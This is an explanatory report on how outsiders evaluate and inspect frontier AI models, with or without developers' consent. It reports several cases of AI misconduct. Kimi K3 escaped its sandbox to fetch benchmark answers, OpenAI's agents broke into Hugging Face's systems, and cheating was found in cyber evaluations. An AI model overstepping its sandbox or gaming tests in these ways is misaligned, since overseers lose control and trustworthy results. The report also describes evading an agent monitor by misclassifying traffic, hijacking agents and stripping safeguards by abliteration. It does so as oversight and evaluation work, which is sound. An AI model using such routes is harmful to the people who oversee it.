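# Evaluating and Inspecting Frontier AI Systems Without the Developer's or Government's Consent

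## What consent controls, and the ways it is withheld

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, most of them large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders have two ways to find out whether such a model is dangerous. Evaluation means testing the model's capabilities, its behaviour, and the safeguards meant to stop misuse, for example by checking whether it can break into a computer network. Inspection means examining the facilities, records, staff and internal systems behind the model. An inspector might read the company's logs to see whether the model has already tried to break into a network.

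Most evaluation and inspection of frontier AI systems happens because the developer agrees to it. Evaluators don't need that agreement for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But many leading models are hosted, meaning they run only on servers that the provider controls, and everyone else reaches them through an app or a programming interface (API). For a hosted model, the developer's consent determines whether a test takes place, which version of the model the evaluator reaches, how much of its inner workings the evaluator can see, what documents come with it, how long the work can last and what the public gets to read.

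Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. In the Google-funded paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list model theft and stolen credentials among the risks. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security and evaluators then lack the information to do the job properly.

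### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and time to work on it. An evaluator with no access before release tests the commercial product like any other customer. Such tests can show what the public is exposed to, but they are a poor guide to what the model could do, because the product's guardrails hide the model's full capabilities and usage limits can keep samples too small for sound statistics.

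Black-box access usually means sending inputs and reading outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include privileges that ordinary customers lack: versions of the model without its training to refuse harmful requests, the raw text of its reasoning, and the ability to turn off the safety filters. With these, an evaluator can test whether the model can do something dangerous when it is trying to help, and how much the filters block. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure doesn't rule it out, since evaluators can sample only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and a better prompt might have worked. Black-box methods also have a poor record of finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

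Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model assigned to each word of its output, and so estimate how likely a behaviour is without drawing thousands of samples. Or the evaluator might train the model further on chosen data, which helps show what a determined attacker could get out of it.

With white-box access, an evaluator can read and alter the model's internal activity to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming on a test or has a capability that no prompt has brought out. These techniques have worked on open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted them on a closed one.

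The same authors group these into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box with comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days for the work, and AL3 allows more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had less time. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who tests a hosted model without permission falls below AL1, which the authors regard as the minimum under the European code.

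None of these levels reveals much about what happens inside the company. For that, evaluators need an embedded assessment, in which they work inside the developer with almost the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that only this kind of access lets outsiders judge properly whether a developer's monitoring catches misbehaving AI agents, whether anyone acts on the alerts, and whether limits on the agents' permissions hold.

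### The voluntary system in late 2026

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the office since 2024, renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The five developers let CAISI test models before release, sometimes in classified settings, and frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

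The work has found security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, to learn the product's architecture, then attacked the released version. The team found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack succeeded in about half of the team's attempts.

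CAISI cannot require any of this. The Next Web pointed out when the new agreements appeared that the companies may withdraw at any time, and that the office can neither subpoena documents nor block a release. A company that discovered a dangerous capability could withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

The office has since grown weaker. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Developers still consent to CAISI's tests, but the public no longer learns the results. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

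CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Besides access to models, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how their safeguards fit together and where they were known to be weak.

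Embedded assessments are newer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be reviewed. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and a test through an API probably wouldn't have found it.

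The second exercise took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days on site. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. Charnock and colleagues count both exercises as useful but limited, which seems right, since three people can reconstruct parts of one incident in six days but can't vouch for the whole company.

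In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) set out the terms.

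| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
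| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a further eight weeks or so planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Goodfire's work may be the white-box study of a closed model that was missing in January, but Goodfire's main audience is the developer, which makes it an odd independent check.

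### Refusal by degrees

A developer can withhold consent by leaving a request unanswered. If the evaluator has no power to compel a reply, this has the same effect as a refusal but leaves almost no record. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels most of its model evaluations "Partnership", but it labels the June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". That label would apply whether the developers rejected a request, ignored one, or were never asked.

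Delay is harder to classify. The Hugging Face investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they needed three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after flagging gaps in the data. METR and Redwood praised the access OpenAI eventually gave, so there may have been no obstruction. Even without obstruction, an evaluator working against a release date would have lost the same days.

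The most visible concession in the November terms is the narrower scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study was "less expansive". None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. They also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, a limit that Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained about in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says the access is enough to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which may be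 true within the areas it agreed to open.

Developers can also control who takes part in an assessment. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors may ask for more names. Vetting assessors is ordinary practice in sensitive industries, but choosing which employees they may speak to is more concerning, because employees with awkward information are the least likely to share it with the company's knowledge.

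A developer that has consented to every earlier step of an evaluation can still stop the results from being published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators as recently as the 5th of that month. Their stated worry was trade secrets. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence weeks earlier.

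Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted confidential information removed but did not want approval over full texts, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

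Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than a blanket right of approval because readers can at least see where something is missing.

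The need for a developer's consent can also influence a report without any redaction. METR and Redwood told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and editing the Hugging Face report. An evaluator who depends on future invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, even if no contract requires it.

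### Who can refuse, and when a yes counts

The developer, its home government and any state that hosts its data centres can each refuse access. The home government can obstruct access even when the company is willing. The Next Web reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model beyond a first group of partners, while the EU was asking for access. A host state controls inspectors' physical access to the data centres on its territory, wherever the company has its headquarters.

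Under International Atomic Energy Agency rules that Charnock and colleagues cite, a state must consent to each nuclear inspector, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the state's representatives may accompany them. So a state can accept inspection in general and still negotiate who comes and where they go, much as OpenAI does with its assessors.

Pressure makes consent harder to distinguish from compulsion. CAISI's May agreements came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering mandatory review, and The Next Web interpreted them partly as cooperation offered before it became compulsory. A workable test is what the party would lose by refusing. An agreement is consent, however grudging, if the party would lose only what others were already free to withhold, such as a customer's order or a legislature's willingness to wait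 before legislating. It is compliance if refusing would break the law or bring a penalty that takes away something the party already had a right to. The CAISI agreements count as consent under this test because any of the five companies could have left the next day without committing an offence.

Consent is harder to judge when refusing an evaluation would lose the developer business. A buyer who wants an audit before signing is bargaining, but a government that closes its whole market to uninspected models is using public power, and a developer that cannot survive without that market has little real choice. The threat of official sanctions also undermines consent. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its guardrails on autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about evaluation, but a developer that accepted testing for fear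 of a similar designation would not be consenting freely.

An evaluator who meets a refusal, whole or partial, has five routes left:

- Test whatever is already within reach, by downloading open-weight models or using hosted ones as a member of the public.
- Rely on a government with jurisdiction over the developer to compel access by law.
- Have a government that controls a valuable market make inspection a condition of entry.
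- Inspect under an international agreement that binds states to admit inspectors even when a particular visit is unwelcome.
- Observe from outside, using satellite images, public records and other traces that a closed developer or state leaves behind.

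## Testing open-weight and publicly available models without asking

Many of China's leading AI developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign government can test those models without asking anyone. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the US government's CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, CAISI said in September 2025 when it released its findings on the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

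### From download to publication

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of the procedure. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud-based servers. CAISI sent no queries to Z.ai's API or to other companies that host the model.

The evaluator then has to make sure it is running the model properly. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which saves memory but can make the model less capable. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to customers. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced its published scores on two benchmarks, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics. This check matters more when the developer takes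 no part, because nobody from the company is there to point out a configuration mistake that makes the model look weaker than it is.

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but the answers may be in a model's training data, or the model may find them online. During one security test, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got through a gap in its sandbox and fetched the reference solutions from GitHub, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Unpublished tests reduce this problem, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI uses both kinds. Its unpublished PortBench has a model rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, then runs the result against hidden test cases.

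A score also depends on how hard the evaluator works to bring out the model's full ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. For long tasks, CAISI ran every model in the same agent program, which lets a model run commands and read the results. It also gave each model the same budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). UK AISI has found that raising token budgets changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

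To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answers. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The lag between two countries is roughly the time since the leading country released a model of the same ability as the other country's.

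CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after the model's release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants faster assessments. It proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The Chinese editors called the report a product of confrontational thinking. Three days is enough to run a few benchmarks but probably not to investigate a surprising result.

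### What downloadable weights add

An evaluator who tests a hosted model needs an account, which the provider can close if the tests break its terms of service. The evaluator also has to trust that the provider is serving the model it names. An evaluator who downloads the weights has a fixed copy that the developer can't alter or withdraw, and can run it as often as the budget allows. The developer also doesn't see the questions, so an unpublished test stays private.

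The evaluator can also change the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", the removal of a model's safety constraints. After downloading the model, the evaluator can also train it further and conduct white-box studies without negotiating for either.

CAISI made little use of the open weights in its GLM-5.2 evaluation. It left each model's trained-in refusals in place and tested no abliterated versions, which have those refusals removed. It described its misuse results as a lower bound because they measure only what prompting can achieve. This was a missed opportunity, since a competent attacker would remove the refusals and testing a modified model would better reflect the threat. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ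 in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If the committee is right, evaluators should examine the models' internals as well as score their answers.

Running the largest models is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, put the cost of hosting it at millions to tens of millions of yen. A government office can afford that, but a volunteer researcher probably has to use someone else's servers and give up some of the advantages of self-hosting.

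### What CAISI found in DeepSeek and Kimi models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The US models' lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), compared with 8% for the US models.

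TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally. The security figures therefore apply to companies that download the model and run it without extra protection. DeepSeek's own app might do better if the company filters requests before they reach the model. CAISI later acknowledged in the GLM-5.2 report that tests through a developer's API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

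Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi solved 40% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, Kimi scored 56.2% and GPT-5 scored 63%. Kimi scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, the highest of the seven models in CAISI's table. It also repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

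CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results on 1 May. The model performed at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it performed at the level of models only about two months old. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Published? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
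|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
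| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On CAISI's overall scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula predicts that DeepSeek V4 succeeds about 7% of the time. If GPT-5 also sits near 800, the US frontier rose by roughly 460 points in about eight months, and a 28-point error corresponds to about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests could change the estimate much more than this sampling error does.

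### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selective set of tests because of what they called the "specifics" of the model's hosting setup.

No public source establishes whether Moonshot agreed to the test or helped with it, and the institutes did not make clear whose servers they used. Moonshot was short of computing capacity that week. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch. Capacity limits may have restricted the testers too. The testers may also have been reluctant to send unpublished test questions to a server somebody else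 controlled. Either would explain the short list of tests, but the institutes confirmed neither.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It gives the model a known vulnerability and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading US models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi never reached the most serious stage, running any code on the target, while the US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

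About two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. The model's two official scores differ by three points, which is a reason not to read too much into Kimi's eight-point lead over it.

In the other test, a model tries to break into a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable US models had completed it in six or seven. One completion shows that Kimi can sometimes do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalise actions that would have set off an alarm, so success there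 doesn't mean that Kimi could break into a well-run company.

The estimate of Kimi's overall cyber capability had a wider error range than the estimates for other models because it was based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. This removed the hosting obstacle, but as of 25 November UK AISI listed no fuller evaluation of Kimi K3 among its posts.

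The US half of the comparison depended on consent, because the institutes tested the US models with their safety filters disabled, which they could hardly have done without the developers' help. Disabling the filters was the right choice for measuring capability, since a model that refuses to write an exploit scores the same as one that can't. Kimi's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the tasks, so refusals probably didn't lower its score.

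But the resulting gap compares what the models can do without filters, and the public versions of the US models have their filters on. A criminal may therefore get more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger US model that blocks him, and these results don't show how often that would happen. Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison, because they don't have the unfiltered US models and the institutes didn't identify the top US models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

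### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has publicly taken a side. In CAISI's press release for its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own summaries can be ungenerous too. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, but in its own table Kimi scored 50.5% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek.

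Critics online have complained that US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run. DeepSeek V4's results partly support this. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the seven published tests but trailed it by 16 and 17 points on the two unpublished ones. CAISI also weights its five fields equally, so about half the weight across the nine tests DeepSeek V4 took falls on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test, its three worst results.

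CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it can't have run a larger set and reported only the nine that favored American companies. DeepSeek gives no such assurance about its own list. But a suite fixed in advance can still be unbalanced, and CAISI pointed to no dated public list that would let outsiders confirm the commitment. The suite also changed within ten weeks, with the GLM-5.2 report adding ExploitBench and dropping ARC-AGI-2. There may be a good reason for the change, but CAISI didn't give one.

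CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so its unpublished PortBench questions left its systems only when it tested the American models. No evidence suggests that any company trained on the questions, but CAISI should tell readers what prevents this.

The most likely explanation for DeepSeek's weak scores on the unpublished tests is that the model is better prepared for well-known public tests than for unfamiliar work, although it also did badly on CAISI's published hacking test. Jack Clark (2026), who is hardly neutral as a co-founder of Anthropic, interprets UK AISI's results similarly in *Import AI 465*. He argues that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones.

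The cost comparison is easier to criticise. In 2025 CAISI reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. For a new comparison in 2026, CAISI said it excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks, then those that cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. This method removes the expensive US models that would make DeepSeek look cheap. It suits a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it can't support a general claim that American AI is cheaper. The think-tank report that Huxiu translated found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

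CAISI listed among its key findings that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack it tried. Its decision to publish both results suggests that it was not simply producing propaganda.

The statistics deserve some caution because AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard methods of this kind were designed (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*). CAISI's version also gives each model a single ability score. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking gets a score in between, so the measured lag depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator chose.

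Other evaluators' results are the best check on CAISI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and, for the newer GLM-5.3, an estimate of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Bloomberg Intelligence found a much smaller gap on one public benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That gap is measured in points rather than months, and a difference of several points between models near the top of such a table often means little.

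CAISI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones therefore looks sound. The eight-month figure is less certain and is towards the high end of these estimates. If CAISI wants people outside Washington to believe that figure, it should let an institute in a third country run PortBench on the same models and publish the results.

### What public products can't reveal

CAISI's chart compares the best publicly released models from each country's developers. If a laboratory keeps a stronger model for its own use, outsiders can't test it, so the true gap between the laboratories could be wider or narrower than eight months. Publishing weights is a form of consent, since the developer chooses which model to expose and when. Moonshot couldn't stop people from testing Kimi K3 once they had downloaded it, but it could have chosen not to release it.

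An evaluator also can't learn from a downloaded model how the developer uses AI internally, which embedded assessments examine. The evaluator can measure whether a model can attack a network but can't see whether the company's own agents have tried to. Other people's use of an open-weight model is equally hard to observe, because they can run it on their own machines, where neither the developer nor the evaluator can see it.

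A model's training history is even harder to recover. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling US models on a large scale to build Kimi K3 and of using Nvidia chips that US law bars from export to China. Moonshot had not responded to either accusation when Business Standard reported them.

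Even if Kimi K3's answers resemble those of an American model, testing can't show whether Moonshot copied them deliberately or the web pages in its training data already contained them. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained its V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain many answers from OpenAI's models. To check that statement, an inspector would need the training data and the records of how DeepSeek collected it.

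The model's answers provide even less evidence about the accusation concerning chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such checks into two tasks. The inspector has to confirm that the developer really used the models, data and code it declared, and then that no undeclared data centre or training run exists. The paper proposes using security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. All but the last two require cooperation from the developer or its government, or the power to compel it.

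## Whether the tested model is the model in use

An evaluator of a hosted model sees only the answers and the model name that the provider supplies. The provider may have changed the model since last week or be sending some requests to a cheaper one. It may also recognise the evaluator's account and treat it better than other customers'.

Model substitution means serving a different model or version from the one named. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider might substitute a smaller or compressed model to save money, or reroute requests because its servers are busy. Whatever the reason, a safety evaluator's results then describe the wrong model.

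Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known example of a gap between the tested model and the released one. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public couldn't download. The released version later ranked far lower. Meta's announcement had called the tested version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions.

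Meta had also tested many models privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025 alone, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Providers could test several variants at once without having to release any. Choosing the best scorer from many variants inflates the score even if nobody cheats. If 27 variants were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, chance alone would put the top scorer about two standard errors above its true level.

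Outsiders could establish the difference in Llama 4's case because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version. With a hosted model, they have to infer any difference from the model's answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that they came from different models. The evaluator has to collect many answers from each source and compare the overall patterns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that does this using only the text of answers from a trusted reference copy of the model and from the API under suspicion.

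The test first measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count *k*. If *p* and *p′* are two reference answers to a prompt, and *q* and *q′* are two API answers to the same prompt, the distance between the sources is

D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where E means the average over many pairs. Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

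To test whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the evaluator can pool the answers, shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" many times, and recalculate D after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the sources differ.

Gao and colleagues used 250 answers from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. The test's median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of changes to the model, including compression and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as AI-generated). It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit parameters much less often. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between models from different families, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

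They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that claimed to serve Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as a completely different model would have been. The test can't tell whether the cause was compression, a software mistake or another model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. He and his co-authors disclosed this and said they had shared nothing with the providers before publication.)

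When Cai and colleagues tried the same method in 2025, they got worse results. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when the provider used the compressed model for only 20% of answers. They also warned that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Evaluators should therefore use new questions that resemble ordinary use, rather than rely on a public benchmark.

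### What the 2026 tests can detect

Newer tests need fewer tokens or catch smaller substitutions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites, and the favourites differ from one model to another, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. For each question, the evaluator calculates

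χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is how often an endpoint gave a particular answer and E is how often it would have done so if both endpoints had the same preferences. The sum runs over every answer at both endpoints. Miao and colleagues combine the results from five questions in a way that gives the most weight to the most suspicious one, so that four uninformative questions don't drown out a revealing one.

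An audit takes 250 requests, 50 for each question. Building the reference fingerprint takes 5,000 requests, but the evaluator can reuse it. For the four models in the cost analysis, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. That average weights 16 endpoints equally, and only one of them was honest, so the test could still wrongly flag an honest endpoint up to 8% of the time.

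The bigger weakness is that the test detects changes in settings as well as changes of model. When the researchers kept DeepSeek Flash but added an instruction such as "answer in lower case", the model passed at most 1% of audits. Consumer apps usually add their own hidden instructions, so an evaluator who compares an app with the developer's API will often find a difference even if both run the same model.

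Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *API-TAIL*. Their test calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, after adjusting for the provider's apparent temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are). It then counts the answers whose improbability is more than three standard deviations above what is normal for the claimed model. Occasionally substituting another model produces a few such outliers, rather than the small shift across all answers that a different temperature causes.

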